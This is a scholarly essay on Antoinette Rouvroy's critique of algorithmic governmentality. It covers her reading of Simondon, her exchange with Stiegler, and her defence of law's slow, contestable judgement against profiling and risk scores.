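# Antoinette Rouvroy on emancipation from algorithmic government: Simondon, the disparate and the uncertainty of law

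## What Rouvroy opposes and what she wants to save

Antoinette Rouvroy is a Belgian legal philosopher at the University of Namur. She received her doctorate in law from the European University Institute in Florence in 2006, according to the University of Namur's *Antoinette Rouvroy* profile, with a thesis on genetics and justice subtitled "Sustaining Uncertainty". She has written with Thomas Berns, who works on the political history of statistics, since at least 2009. Together they developed the idea of "algorithmic governmentality", which means governing people by collecting data about them, finding correlations in it and acting in advance on what they might do.

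Readers know the pair mostly for their attack on algorithmic government. But the two also want to save something, and their choice is odd because it is neither privacy nor individual freedom in the usual sense.

"Governmentality" is a term from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who used "governing" to mean steering conduct in general. Rouvroy (2013) uses "government" just as broadly in *The end(s) of critique*. In this sense, anyone who shapes what other people can do governs them, so her critique covers insurers, employers and search engines as well as the state.

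### Three stages and a statistical double

Rouvroy and Berns (2013), in *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation*, divide the process into three stages but admit that these merge in practice. Liz Carey-Libbrecht translated it into English as *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation*.

Algorithmic government starts with collecting data. Governments gather data for security and budgeting, firms for marketing and stock control, and scientists for research, while people post a lot about themselves without being asked. Everything is kept by default, so most of the data are stored before anyone has decided what to use them for. Rouvroy and Berns say that people abandon these traces more than they hand them over. Nobody steals or quite asks for the data, and theft would at least give the owner something to resist. Consent means little because people cannot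 weigh up a use that no one has thought of yet.

The next stage is data mining, in which software searches the mass of data for correlations. Older statistics tested a hypothesis chosen in advance, whereas data mining draws the hypothesis from the data. Rouvroy and Berns (2010), in *Le nouveau pouvoir statistique*, had already stressed that such knowledge predicts behaviour without explaining it. They accept the use of correlations, provided that the people who use them keep doubting them, distinguish correlation from cause, and remember that politics sometimes consists in refusing to act on a correlation. In their example, an insurer who priced each customer's risk exactly and in real time would no longer be pooling risk, which is the purpose of insurance.

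In the third stage, somebody applies the resulting profile to a person to decide on a loan, a premium, an operation or a suggested purchase. In the interview *Le gouvernement algorithmique ou l'art de ne pas changer le monde*, Rouvroy (2016) describes a lender who ignores the applicant's job, finances and family. As if default were contagious, the lender uses the default rate among people who live in the same kind of neighbourhood, use the same kind of shops and visit the same online forums.

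Each round of action produces data for the next. A wrong prediction becomes data that helps refine the profile, so failure never causes a crisis. In screening for fraud or terrorism, a false alarm does not even count as a failure, because the aim is to catch every true case, however many innocent people are also flagged.

The lender in this story deals only with a set of correlations that stands in for the applicant. Rouvroy and Berns call such a set our "statistical double". They object mainly that the double is too detached from us. We have no relationship with it, yet the people who govern by it need nothing else. The usual complaint about surveillance, that someone is taking what belongs to us, concerns them less. Older forms of power at least gave their subjects something to relate to. The confessional produced people who searched their souls, the law produced people who cared about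 equality and fair procedure, and even the statisticians' "average man" gave people someone to differ from. An applicant who never sees her profile can't recognise herself in it or oppose it.

They reject, however, the idea that digital technology dissolves the individual, and point out that social networks create "hyper-subjects" obsessed with producing a self. They even allow that a smart environment might free the mind for better choices by sparing us trivial ones. But they see fewer and fewer occasions to become a subject, by which they mean moments when someone has to reflect, object, or explain what she wants and why.

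### The airline ticket, and pre-emption

The 2013 article gives the example of a flight from Brussels to Pisa, leaving in three days. You find a fare of 180 euros on the site of company Y. That seems a bit high, so you try company Z and search elsewhere, find nothing better, and come back half an hour later to a fare of 230. The site has profiled you as a "captive traveller" because your browsing and departure date suggest that you really need the ticket. The increase also alarms you into buying at once, because you think the fare will keep rising. You would have paid 180 if you had switched to another computer with a different IP address.

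Rouvroy and Berns present this example as a hypothetical: *let's say* a price of 180 euros appears, *suppose* you find nothing better. They don't name the airline, they report only that some travel sites supposedly use this kind of pricing, and they didn't test it. A fare can also jump by 50 euros because the cheaper seats have gone. Only the drop back to 180 on the second computer would point to profiling, and someone would have to check whether it happens. The example is therefore very weak evidence about airlines, but it makes a mechanism clear. On their account, "personalised" selling fits the customer's desires to the offer by provoking a purchase before the customer has had time to form a desire.

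The ticket is a mild case, since the buyer can still close the browser. Rouvroy's stronger criticism is of pre-emption, which she defines in the interview as making something possible either certain or impossible. Pre-emption differs from prevention, but in 2010 Rouvroy and Berns still used "preventive" and "pre-emptive" side by side for measures that make an act physically impossible. Pre-emption replaces prevention only in the 2013 article.

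Speeding shows the difference between preventing and pre-empting, though the example is not theirs. A council that wants to prevent speeding asks why people do it. It may find that delivery firms set impossible schedules, and do something about the schedules. It may also warn drivers and fine them. A council that pre-empts speeding requires a device that holds every car to the limit. Nobody disobeys, so there is no one to charge, no court hears about the schedules, and they stay as they were. Rouvroy's objection is roughly that pre-emption does away with disobedience, judgement and punishment together, and makes the norm itself hard to detect or dispute. Everyone would at least know about the speed device, but a profile that keeps an offer off someone's screen is much harder to notice.

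### The virtual, the world and reality

Many readers will still think the speed limiter is a good idea. What does a driver who never meant to speed lose by having one?

She loses what Rouvroy calls the virtual, or potentiality, which has nothing to do with computer simulation. It is what a person or a situation could do or become without having done so, including the power not to do it. Rouvroy and Berns describe it as the dimension of possibility that keeps the actual always trembling a little with the chance of becoming something else. Rouvroy also takes from the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben the point that an ability exists even when it is not used, and does not vanish when it is. Suppose one driver could do 80 but keeps to 50, and another has a car that cannot go faster than 50. A log of the two journeys would show no difference, but only the first driver is keeping a rule. Rouvroy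 holds that our power as subjects consists precisely in our capacity not to do everything we are capable of. The limiter removes this capacity, while a law that threatens a fine leaves it intact.

The other pair of terms, *world* and *reality*, comes from the French sociologist Luc Boltanski. The world is everything that happens, and reality is the ordered picture that institutions make of it with their categories, statistics and calculated risks. No such picture could cover everything that happens.

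Rouvroy illustrates this with Street Bump, an app introduced by the city of Boston. As she describes it, location data from people's phones show where they swerve to avoid a hole, and when several people swerve in the same place, the city sends someone to repair it. But fewer people own smartphones in poor districts, so those districts get fewer repairs. The holes belong to the world and the city's map of them to reality, so a street full of holes can appear on the map to be in perfect condition.

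Following Boltanski, Rouvroy argues that this gap between the map and the street makes criticism possible. If there were only the map, its order would seem to stand by itself, and a resident who complained would simply be mistaken. Because the street exists apart from the map, she can point to something the map had no room for, and so show that it is a map that somebody drew in a particular way. Rouvroy also borrows from Foucault a demanding idea of criticism as challenging the categories through which we see and judge people, whereas ordinary judgement only applies them. A resident who asks the city to repair her street too is making a fair request, but she accepts the city's method. She would be challenging that method if she asked why the city should learn about holes from people with smartphones.

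Rouvroy argues that data mining narrows the gap because its users mistake the digital record for the world itself, as if no one's judgement had shaped it. In her example from hiring, men hold most of the well-paid jobs, so software that learns from this fact to recommend candidates will build a profile of high performance that favours men. An old prejudice then looks like objective data, which makes it hard to challenge. A woman who disputes her score appears to be disputing the facts, when she is objecting to the conditions that produced them, which the data don't record.

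Rouvroy sets aside whether the predictions are any good and asks which efforts of interpretation and judgement people give up when they rely on them. That is a reasonable choice of subject, but it makes her claim about the gap conditional. The gap narrows where officials and employers treat the record as the whole truth, and she does not show how often they do, which is an empirical question. In the interview, she says more precisely that neutralising uncertainty is not the same as abolishing it. Unforeseen things still happen, but the system keeps people from talking about them or acting on them. Even this may be too strong for Boston, where she could see the gap and talk about it.

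### Neither the sovereign individual nor her data

Rouvroy calls the autonomous subject of liberal theory a "functional fiction", useful and in places even necessary, to which nothing in experience corresponds. She therefore doesn't defend the free, rational individual against algorithmic government, and writes that there has never been anything to be nostalgic about. Yet the law cannot work without presupposing such a person. She sees no contradiction in doubting that a unified self exists while still needing the notion of a person to organise duties and respect.

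Rouvroy thinks the subject exists only as a process. She draws on the American philosopher Judith Butler, for whom people become subjects by giving an account of themselves, whether or not the account is true. Someone must ask for the account and hear it, so the process goes on between people. This explains why Rouvroy can call the liberal subject a fiction and still object when a lender's software passes the applicant over. The applicant has lost an occasion on which she would have had to speak for herself, even though she had no finished inner self for the software to damage.

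It also explains her impatience with data protection, the standard legal remedy. Rouvroy and Berns say they do not regard it as futile, but they object that it puts defensive barriers around the individual, while the government they describe is indifferent to individuals. Article 15 of the 1995 European data protection directive, in force at the time, already protected people against decisions based solely on automated processing. But the protection covered only personal data, meaning data about an identified or identifiable person, and profiling can work with anonymous data. Rouvroy and Berns had argued in 2010 that a right to anonymity also partly misses its target, because a company can adapt someone's surroundings without knowing her name. They added that profiles cut across the groups in which people recognise one another, such as ethnicity, gender or religion, so the people a profile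 harms have no obvious way to find each other and act together.

Rouvroy is equally critical of privacy and transparency tools. She argues that they operate inside the system they are meant to check, and that even if everything became transparent to everybody, there would still be no time or place to contest it. If she means that disclosure is useless, she goes too far, since a rejected applicant who knows the grounds for the decision is surely better placed to object than one who does not. But she is right that disclosure is not enough, because the applicant also needs somebody who is obliged to listen.

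Rouvroy has worked to improve the law she finds wanting, which suggests that she does not think it dispensable. In *Of Data and Men*, a report for the Council of Europe, Rouvroy (2016) made specific proposals for revising Convention 108, the Council's treaty on data protection. She also softened her earlier verdict. In 2013 she had called data protection the epitome of "possessive individualism", the idea that people own themselves and their data as they own property. In the 2016 report she distinguishes a view of personal data as goods that people may sell from a view concerned with the power that data give to those who control them, and she reports that the second prevails in Europe. If she is right, the charge of possessive individualism fits a market in personal data far better than European law.

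Rouvroy's main point still holds after this correction. Stronger data rights would give people more control over what others record about them, but she is concerned with a different kind of loss, "a deprivation which does not have as its opposite, the possession of oneself". She and Berns want to save what they call "the common", a space between people who do not coincide. They say it comes before any individual and that becoming a person depends on it.

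## Simondon's disparate and what escapes computation

Rouvroy and Berns suggest that people become who they are because they do not coincide. They take this idea from Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989), a French philosopher of technology who asked how individuals of every kind, crystals and animals as well as people, come to exist.

### How an individual forms

Philosophers in Aristotle's tradition looked for a "principle of individuation", something in a thing's matter or form that makes it this thing and no other. Simondon objected that such a principle presupposes the individual it should explain. According to *About time*, a review of his main book in *Radical Philosophy*, he also complained that the tradition leaves unclear how matter and form come together. Clay becomes a brick only when someone presses it into a mould. Simondon starts from this kind of operation, which he calls individuation,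 and treats the individual as its result.

Simondon calls what comes before the individual the pre-individual, a field that holds potentials but no separate things yet. To describe it he borrowed metastability from thermodynamics, as Margairaz (2013) points out in *Entre apeiron présocratique et métastabilité thermodynamique*. A metastable system is in an equilibrium that a small internal change can upset. Very pure water, for instance, can stay liquid well below zero until a speck of ice forms in it, and then it freezes. Individuation produces an individual and its surroundings together. It never uses up all of the pre-individual, so a person can always change again from what remains.

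Relations therefore come before the things they relate. A mother and her child, for example, become mother and child through their relation, although we tend to picture two finished individuals who then enter into one. Simondon gives relations the same "rank of being" as individuals.

Among people, he calls this process transindividual, meaning that an "I" and a "we" take shape together. Suppose that the tenants of one landlord each worry privately about the rent. They start to meet, the worry turns into a demand, and one of them discovers that she can speak in public. Neither the group nor, in a sense, the speaker existed before the meetings. Krtolica (2009) quotes Simondon's remark that there is a collective "to the extent that an emotion is structured", which fits the tenants.

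### Two eyes and one depth

Simondon's model for this is ordinary eyesight. Our eyes are a few centimetres apart, so the two retinas receive slightly different images. From these we see depth, which neither image contains. According to *L'anthropotechnologie comme disparation*, the nervous system does not merge the images, average them or pick one. In a passage quoted in Seba.health's *Binocular Vision*, Simondon calls depth "the meaning of the difference of the two givens".

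Simondon also defines information as a tension between two disparate realities. A message that travels from A to B is not yet information in his sense. Its meaning arises only when an individuation discovers the dimension in which the two realities can form a system, as the two images do in depth.

Rouvroy and Berns rely on Gilles Deleuze's reading of Simondon in *Difference and Repetition* (1968). For Deleuze, a metastable state contains at least two orders of magnitude, or scales of reality, with potentials spread between them. The distance between the scales poses an objective problem, which exists whether or not anyone has noticed it. Individuation solves this problem by bringing the "disparates" into communication, and the solution is something new. Rouvroy and Berns quote the philosopher Didier Debaise to show that the possible does not already contain the actual, just as no list of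 flat images contains depth.

Rouvroy and Berns first use "disparation" for the process that brings differences together, and "the disparate" for the coexistence of scales that do not yet communicate. By their last page, they use "disparation" for the gap itself, as Deleuze does.

### A government of relations

Rouvroy and Berns propose that if algorithmic government ignores persons and deals only with their statistical doubles, then it governs relations. A record relates a phone to a place or a customer to a purchase. Data mining finds relations between these relations, and those who use the results act on people's surroundings. An admirer of Simondon might welcome this way of governing because it does not start from ready-made individuals.

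In *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980), Deleuze and Félix Guattari contrasted the tree, with its trunk and branches, with the rhizome, an underground stem like ginger that spreads sideways. The rhizome stood for organisation without a centre or a chain of command. Automatically generated profiles closely resemble a rhizome, because they change constantly as data come in and do not refer to an average man. Rouvroy and Berns even say that the rhizome has now materialised. But they recall that Deleuze and Guattari meant it as a strategy against hierarchy, and it is of little use against a power that has none.

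They make clear that their target is this apparent fit, and that they have no quarrel with Simondon or with Deleuze and Guattari. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Individuation needs the disparate, because only scales that do not yet communicate pose a problem without a ready-made answer.
2. Data mining removes the disparate by putting everything on one plane, where measurements relate only to other measurements.
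3. Anything that might still upset this plane either cannot happen, because of pre-emption, or becomes new data that refine the model.
4. So a government that works entirely through relations obstructs individuation.

The authors place the data on a single plane even though they call them perfectly heterogeneous. The data come from everywhere, but once a heartbeat and a supermarket receipt are entries in a database, software can compare them without anyone having to ask how they are related.

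Rouvroy and Berns argue that algorithmic government also harms relations by "monadologising" them. In Leibniz's philosophy, a monad is a simple substance, complete in itself, that nothing can enter or leave. A monadologised relation becomes a fixed state, even a status, as if it were itself an individual. The landlord's software might find that people who shop at certain stores tend to pay late, and put our tenants in a risk group. Each tenant now has an attribute that links her to the others without any exchange between them.

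This conclusion is not very surprising. In a footnote, the authors say that they use "relation" for data in its rawest sense, an operation that links *a* and *b* and can ignore what lies behind them. Nobody should expect such a relation to do what a relation does in Simondon. The argument works well against people who think that anything shaped like a network must be liberating, but other readers will learn less from it than its length suggests.

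Using eyesight as the model also raises a difficulty. Robots with two cameras routinely compute depth from the mismatch between the images, so software can use a disparity. A defender of Rouvroy and Berns could reply that the engineers already knew to look for depth, whereas for Simondon what matters is discovering that dimension. That seems right, but the claim then has to be that data mining never discovers a new dimension, which they assert more than they show.

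### Three open questions, and the common

The article closes with three worries that Rouvroy and Berns say they have not managed to resolve. One is that these relations include nobody else. A user is split into many profiles, but they all describe her own tendencies and risks, so she is a multitude that contains no other people. Rouvroy and Berns ask whether a relation has to be "peopled", even if only by a people that does not exist yet.

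They also worry that if an offer comes before the desire, as with the airline ticket, it may settle, at the pre-individual stage, what people will become.

Their last worry is that these relations do not lead to anything, such as a subject or a people. Playing on the French *relater*, to recount, they say that such relations no longer relate anything. They grant that profiling sweeps away the old hierarchies in which the "normal" man had his place, and they call this a liberation, but not freedom in the strong sense.

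The common, which they want to save, is by contrast a place of *com-parution* (appearing together), where people address one another and give accounts of themselves. People are obliged to speak because they do not coincide; tenants with identical lives and opinions, for example, would have nothing to discuss.

*On phantom publics, clusters, and collectives*, a study of digital border controls, gives some empirical support to the contrast with data-made groups. It finds that the "clusters" these controls produce, which are shifting patterns drawn from broken-up data, defy stable collective representation. Still, the same people could make up both the landlord's risk group and the tenants' meeting. The software doesn't stop them from meeting, but it gives them no reason to meet and may keep them from seeing that they have one.

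### Whether failure can still disturb the system

Much of the argument depends on the premise that failures cannot upset the system. If they could, the system would be metastable after all, and something new could form in it.

Rouvroy and Berns think otherwise because data mining, unlike older statistics, starts from no hypothesis that could turn out to be wrong. They fear that the idea of a project disappears along with the hypothesis. Projects make history because they can misfire, and people then take them up again and change them. Even living organisms, they add, following the philosopher of medicine Georges Canguilhem, change through misfires and monstrosities.

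Rouvroy (2017), in *La vie n'est pas donnée*, argues that learning systems keep things as they are by constantly adapting, because this closes the gap between the model and the world before anyone can intervene. This is plausible for an online bookshop, where a bad recommendation improves the next one and nobody asks whether the shop should be steering people's reading at all.

In the same article, however, she says it is well known that models reproduce the prejudices in their data and sometimes amplify them. This contradicts the premise that the system turns every failure into an improvement. The system can learn only from failures that come back to it as data, and a company that rejects a good candidate never finds out how well that person would have worked. But this limit gives no reason for hope, because an error that nobody records cannot cause a crisis either.

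The financial crash of 2008 is a harder case for them. *The Digital Regime of Truth* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2016) contains a talk Rouvroy gave in Paris in October 2014 and her debate afterwards with the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who ran the seminar. Stiegler recalled that Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, admitted to American legislators that he had been wrong to let financial reasoning be automated, and that the models rested on only twenty years of data. Banks collapsed and governments had to act without knowing what would work, so these errors were not simply absorbed into a better model. Rouvroy and Berns define a crisis as a moment that calls for decision under uncertainty, and they call it the moment of politics.

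They could reply that the banks used the older kind of statistics. But their article quotes Stiegler on computerised finance as a case where people no longer understand the systems they operate, so they can hardly leave finance out. They can still hold the narrower premise that a system can absorb or overlook small errors that hit people one at a time, but not large ones that hit many people at once.

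Berns himself later took a more defensible position. *Le reste de la transparence* (Berns and Frémineur, 2018) draws on Jacques Derrida, who held that a sign works only because people can repeat it outside its first context, and that each repetition alters it. Failure is therefore inherent in all language, and no set of signs, including data, can copy the world perfectly. Berns and Frémineur object to treating correlations as sufficient, as if they left no remainder, but not to correlations themselves. They also observe that the same statistics can reveal discrimination.

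The 2018 article has the better version of the argument. The 2013 article mostly describes a closed system, while the 2018 one describes a pretence of closure, which people can see through and dispute. But if the closure is a pretence, algorithmic government only makes individuation harder, and the claim that it forecloses individuation no longer holds.

### What recording leaves out

In the Paris talk, Rouvroy lists three kinds of "remnants" that escape digital recording and that she thinks give people a basis for resistance.

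Some remnants lie in the past, which is full of abandoned projects and utopias that nobody built. A record of events omits them because it contains only what happened. Rouvroy finds traces of them in works of art and considers them a rich resource for thinking about the future.

Rouvroy treats the future itself as a remnant that escapes computation. She cites Spinoza's remark that we do not know what a body can do, and compares the virtual in a person to utopia in a society, since each is a reserve from which the person or society can still develop. Firms try to act on this reserve early, and her example is Amazon's patent on software for dispatching orders before customers have finalised them.

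Finally, she says that misery and pity cannot be digitised, and that a human judge differs from a robot in this respect.

Rouvroy asks us to imagine life insurers who search social media and mailing lists for applicants who are victims of domestic violence. She says this would be quite easy, because victims go to online forums for advice and support. Insurers could then charge each applicant for her own risk, and would call this fair to lower-risk customers. But they would treat a woman who may die early because of a violent partner as almost dead already, and she would lose her cover.

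Rouvroy offers this as a thought experiment and does not claim that any insurer does it. It widens the idea of potentiality, which had mostly concerned the power not to do what one is capable of. The woman has done nothing, and she loses the possibility of *not undergoing* what is likely to happen to her. Rouvroy also objects that society should share the risk of becoming a victim. This objection is simpler, and I think most readers will find it stronger. It would hold even if the insurer's forecasts were perfect and a clerk had made them by hand.

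### Stiegler's objection and Rouvroy's reply

Stiegler admired the analysis but rejected the idea that some things cannot be digitised. He said that everything can be digitised, and that the real question is whether it can be reduced to calculation. He had worked with digital tools for thirty years, part of that time with the French national library on machines meant to support interpretation. He borrowed Kant's distinction between the understanding, which analyses, and reason, which decides. He thought that machines could take over the understanding, but that someone still has to reason about what to do with the results.

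This improves on her list. An archivist can scan the plans of a town that nobody built, and a hospital can record every sign of a patient's misery. But the scan does not settle whether anyone should now build the town, and the record does not make anyone pity the patient.

Stiegler called for the ability to "de-automatise" rather than a ban on big data. De-automatising means letting automation develop while keeping the power to interrupt it and decide. He also believed that algorithmic government is bound to fail, partly because automation would destroy the wages that consumers live on. He gave little evidence for this economic forecast, which is also hard to reconcile with the claim that failure cannot put the system in crisis. Rouvroy agreed with him that the system is irrational, but in the published exchange she does not explain how the two views fit together.

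Rouvroy begins her reply by saying that people need to be capable of failure. A friend who works in design had told her that he used to cross out his mistakes on paper, where they stayed visible and sometimes led to something interesting, but that on a tablet he deletes them. She says remnants are the equivalent of such failures.

She then turns to the body, arguing that birth, illness, pain and affection are "for the moment" not digitisable, or not entirely, and that they produce the empathy without which the common would be neither bearable nor desirable. The qualification "for the moment" is risky, because new sensors could digitise more of these experiences. She doesn't need it, because her argument requires only that being affected by someone else's pain differs from having a measurement of it, even an exact one.

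In the last part of her reply, Rouvroy says that the common lies in disagreement that nobody foresaw, and she regrets the tendency to demand a shared vocabulary before discussion can begin. Following the sociologist Bruno Latour, she compares this disagreement to an orchestra, whose different instruments make sense together without agreeing. The comparison doesn't fit well, because the players have a score and usually a conductor. People who disagree may also ignore each other. For disagreement to produce anything common, somebody has to be obliged to listen and answer, as in a courtroom.

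## Why law's slowness and uncertainty matter

Courts oblige people to listen and answer, but they are slow, clumsy and usually behind the times. In *Pour une défense de l'éprouvante inopérationnalité du droit*, Rouvroy (2011) lists the usual complaints about law, from its backlog of cases to the inelegance of parliamentary debate, without denying them. She defends the courts partly because of these weaknesses, which she argues keep open the gap between world and reality that criticism needs.

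### What "éprouvante inopérationnalité" means

In everyday French, something *éprouvant* is exhausting, as a lawsuit often is. The verb *éprouver* can mean to feel or undergo something, or to test it, and Rouvroy intends both meanings. People undergo the law because its rules are explicit and get in their way, and even someone who never enters a courtroom knows that a court could summon her. People can also test the law through procedures for contesting a judgment and amending a statute.

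The rest of the title names what Rouvroy opposes, the "opérationnalité sans épreuve" (untested operationality) of prediction by data mining, which she calls digital behaviourism. In *The end(s) of critique*, Rouvroy acknowledges that engineers test such systems, but only for whether they do their job. A court could also consider whether that job should be done at all.

*Inopérationnalité* is law's failure to produce immediate, automatic effects. It has little in common with "inoperativity", a central term in Agamben's philosophy, despite the similar name. Agamben calls something inoperative when people stop using it for its purpose, freeing it for other uses. In *State of Exception*, he imagines that people will one day play with the law as children play with disused objects. Rouvroy, by contrast, wants judges to go on hearing cases and passing sentence.

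Rouvroy takes from Agamben the point about unused abilities that underlies her notion of the virtual, but she also corrects him. He had feared that ethics would collapse once people's identity was reduced to fingerprints and genes, which they cannot control. Rouvroy replies that people's moral capacities may be intact, but she worries that those who govern by profiles no longer appeal to those capacities.

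### Why disobedience has to stay possible

Rouvroy's argument begins with language. Law consists of sentences, and most sentences do not bring about what they describe. Rouvroy points out that a statute forbidding an act never physically prevents it, whereas a norm built into an object can. Suppose, in a case she does not discuss, that one of our tenants stops paying rent because the landlord has left the heating broken for months. The tenant owes the rent by law, but no statute can take the money out of her account. If the landlord's software had collected the rent on the first of the month, she could not have refused.

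People can still disobey a law that threatens punishment. Rouvroy borrows from the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham the observation that every law is two laws, one that directs citizens and one that directs the judge to punish those who do not comply. The second only adds a penalty for disobedience. Rouvroy considers the possibility of disobedience part of law's dignity, though people often treat it as a weakness.

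Because the tenant can disobey, she may have to explain herself in court. Rouvroy distinguishes the causes of an act from its motives, which give it meaning. Perhaps the cause was that the tenant was short of money that month. In court she says she was protesting about the heating, though she may not have put it to herself so clearly before anyone asked. Rouvroy would not call this dishonest because she thinks, like Butler, that people become subjects by giving such an account, even if they did not control the circumstances of their acts.

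In the Paris talk, printed in Rouvroy and Stiegler, Rouvroy gives a graver example. The philosopher Louis Althusser killed his wife in 1980 but never stood trial, because a magistrate ruled that he had not been responsible for his actions. Rouvroy reads his autobiography as the melancholy reflections of a man who had missed the chance to recognize himself afterwards in what he had done.

The tenant's refusal also tests the rule. The judge has to stop and ask whether anyone owes the full rent for a freezing flat. A higher court may disagree, and parliament may change the statute. Rouvroy calls the trial a moment of hesitation and argues that it happens only because somebody resisted.

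The argument is good, but it proves less than Rouvroy wants. It starts from a distinction between written rules and built-in ones, which is not quite the distinction between law and algorithms. A turnstile stops people without using any data, and a profile that only produces suggestions leaves them free to say no. People can also test a rule without disobeying it. If software had taken the rent, the tenant could still sue to get it back. She would have to pay first, find a lawyer and start the case herself, and many tenants would give up. That is a real loss, but tenants could still contest the rule.

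Rouvroy's conclusion about the legal subject is harder to accept. She proposes that jurists stop defining legal subjects as people who master their own intentions, and define them instead as people who give meaning to their conduct afterwards, whether or not they intended it. Rouvroy expects this to help lawyers deal with robots and "smart" environments, in which people and devices share in an action. But courts punish murder more severely than causing a death by carelessness because of what the defendant intended at the time. A judge who cared only about the later account would favour defendants who tell a convincing story. Rouvroy does not explain how courts should grade guilt without considering intention.

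Rouvroy also risks idealising law. Berns, in *Rendre la révolte impossible*, notes that philosophers and citizens take the legal norm as their model for norms in general, and that Foucault showed how reductive this is. Much of law does not look like a trial. A driver caught by a speed camera gets a fine in the post and usually pays it without explaining herself to anyone. But Rouvroy thinks the possibility of a summons matters even if none ever arrives, and the driver can still contest the fine. Rouvroy's argument therefore requires that anyone can obtain a hearing, even if most people never ask for one.

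At the end of *The end(s) of critique*, Rouvroy reduces the contrast between law and algorithmic government to three differences. Under law, people keep their power to act, have a time and a place to see and contest norms, and have to give an account of their actions afterwards. She thinks the third difference may be the most fundamental because it concerns time. In a database every moment is equally present, so a missed payment from ten years ago is as present as one from last week. Someone who tells a court what happened has to put the events in order and show how one led to another.

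### What a court leaves out

Courts also ignore most of what happens, and Rouvroy counts this in their favour. A judge in the tenant's case considers the rent and the heating, but not her shopping or her friends. Most offences also have a limitation period, after which the authorities can no longer prosecute. Rouvroy says this selectivity amounts to a right to be forgotten by default, which lets people start again without everything they ever did determining their future.

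She concludes that courts establish truth in their own way, which has nothing to do with truth in statistics, physics or economics. Her example in Rouvroy and Stiegler is the confession of a crime, which she says counts as true in court because the law gives it that value, regardless of how well it matches what happened. The example is badly chosen. French criminal judges are free to disbelieve a confession, like any other evidence, and they need this freedom because people do confess to things they have not done. Her description fits French civil cases better, since an admission in court binds the party who makes it. An acquittal would have been the best example. Once it is final in France, the defendant is innocent in law even if he did it, and he cannot be tried again even if new data emerges.

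Rouvroy wants law to aim at justice, so she does not think the law's own truth is enough. In a note to the 2011 essay, she adopts the account of law and justice in Derrida's *Force of Law*. Derrida held that law consists of rules, which people can apply and calculate with, whereas justice concerns the single case, which no rule fits exactly in advance. A judge has to respect the rules and still decide, each time, whether and how they apply. A case is undecidable in this sense when the rules do not settle it but the judge still must. Derrida calls this an *épreuve* too, without which a judge would only be running a program.

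This gives Rouvroy a strong reason to defend judgement but hardly any to defend delay. Derrida insisted that justice cannot wait, and he was wary of the word "horizon" because it suggests something people wait for. Rouvroy nonetheless calls justice an "undecidable horizon".

Undecidability may not distinguish law from technology either, since *On the Undecidability of Legal and Technological Regulation* (Kalulé, 2019) applies the idea to both. Someone designing a risk score, for instance, has to decide what it should measure and what score counts as too high, and no rule settles those choices in advance.

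### The judge and the reoffending score

In Rouvroy and Stiegler, Rouvroy gives the example of a judge deciding whether to release a prisoner early. Software compares the prisoner with profiles of typical reoffenders and produces a recommendation. Rouvroy grants that this may be progress towards one kind of objectivity. She thinks it also makes us lose something in our understanding of justice, but she leaves her audience to work out the details.

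If the score is high and the judge follows it, nothing the prisoner could have said about training as a cook or breaking with his old friends would have made any difference. He cannot really dispute the grounds for the refusal either, because they concern other people who resemble him. Judges, and in the end parliament, should decide how much risk a town should accept to give a man another chance, but here the cut-off in the software sets that level without anyone having to consider the question.

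If a judge releases a prisoner with a high risk score and he commits another crime, she is, as Rouvroy points out, personally responsible for having gone against the machine. If she follows the score and keeps him in prison, nobody can show that she was wrong, because she will never learn whether he would have reoffended. So although the score is officially only advice, she has every reason to follow it. A low score may give a timid judge cover for releasing someone. Scores therefore don't necessarily make judges harsher, but they do let judges make decisions without having to answer for them.

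Rouvroy's picture of the trial does not quite fit a release hearing. At a trial, the defendant can give an account of something he did, but a release hearing concerns what he will do. Judges were guessing about that long before they had software, and when they keep a man locked up for fear of his next crime, they are already pre-empting him. He cannot explain a crime he has not committed, but he can promise not to commit it, and that promise means something only because he will be able to break it. Rouvroy's account allows for this, since she describes people as stretched between memories and projects, but she does not develop the point.

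Under Rouvroy's argument, the judge may consider the score, but she must hear the prisoner with an open mind and give her own reasons whether she follows the score or departs from it. A busy court will find this hard. Harkens (2018), in *The Ghost in the Legal Machine*, argues that profiling attracts lawyers because they are short of time and resources. Harkens is more hopeful than Rouvroy about criticising such systems, provided that lawyers make good use of the creative side of law.

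### Rouvroy's later work on law

Rouvroy has moved away from the objection many critics would make to the reoffending score, that it is biased or secret. In a paper she was preparing in 2023, she treats this kind of criticism as old-fashioned. Her case against algorithmic jurisprudence instead contrasts law, which has built up over time out of texts that people can read and interpret, with "algorithmic realism", roughly the hope of governing society directly from data without language getting in the way. Drawing on Althusser's late "materialism of the encounter", she argues that legal subjects form through encounters with others, and that this process needs its own time. If she is right, even a fair and fully transparent score would be a poor substitute for a hearing.

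Rouvroy has continued to work on the subject, according to her University of Namur profile. In January 2025 she published *Force sans loi* (force without law), an article on algorithmic capitalism and the crises of democracy whose title looks like a reversal of Derrida's title. That September she contributed an abstract on "the Politics of In(de)termination" to a conference on law and algorithms, and in February 2026 she gave a talk on digitalisation, uncertainty and regulating the unknown.

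Her contrast between law, which works through language, and data, which bypass it, has since become less sharp. The Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice, CEPEJ, lists 176 digital tools for the justice system, 51 of which it added in 2025. It reports that legal professionals increasingly use large language models, which generate text, for research and drafting. Such a model could write the refusal of early release in good legal prose, but Rouvroy's argument also requires somebody who takes responsibility for the reasons and has to defend them if the prisoner appeals.

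### Predictability and the right to argue

A lawyer might say that Rouvroy has the purpose of law backwards. People want to know what they may do before they do it. A tenant, for example, wants to know whether she can withhold the rent before she risks eviction. Vague rules mostly help officials and people with good lawyers. Bentham, from whom Rouvroy takes her analysis of punishment, criticized English judges for making law as a man makes laws for his dog, by waiting until it does something wrong and then beating it.

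Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal philosopher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel who has edited a book with Rouvroy, answers this better than Rouvroy does. In her view, the rule of law requires that people can foresee roughly how a court will treat them (predictability) and can argue that it should treat them differently (contestability). Written law can provide both because its words are stable enough to guide people and open enough to allow more than one reading.

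In *Law as Information in the Era of Data-Driven Agency* (2016), Hildebrandt urges lawyers neither to embrace nor to reject technology, and to work with the computer scientists who design it. In *Algorithmic regulation and the rule of law* (2018), she draws a distinction that Rouvroy tends to blur, between code-driven regulation, in which somebody writes the rule into software, and data-driven regulation, which relies on machine learning. The software that collects the rent is code-driven, and it takes away the tenant's power to disobey. The reoffending score, which is data-driven, leaves the judge free to decide but may take away the prisoner's chance to persuade her.

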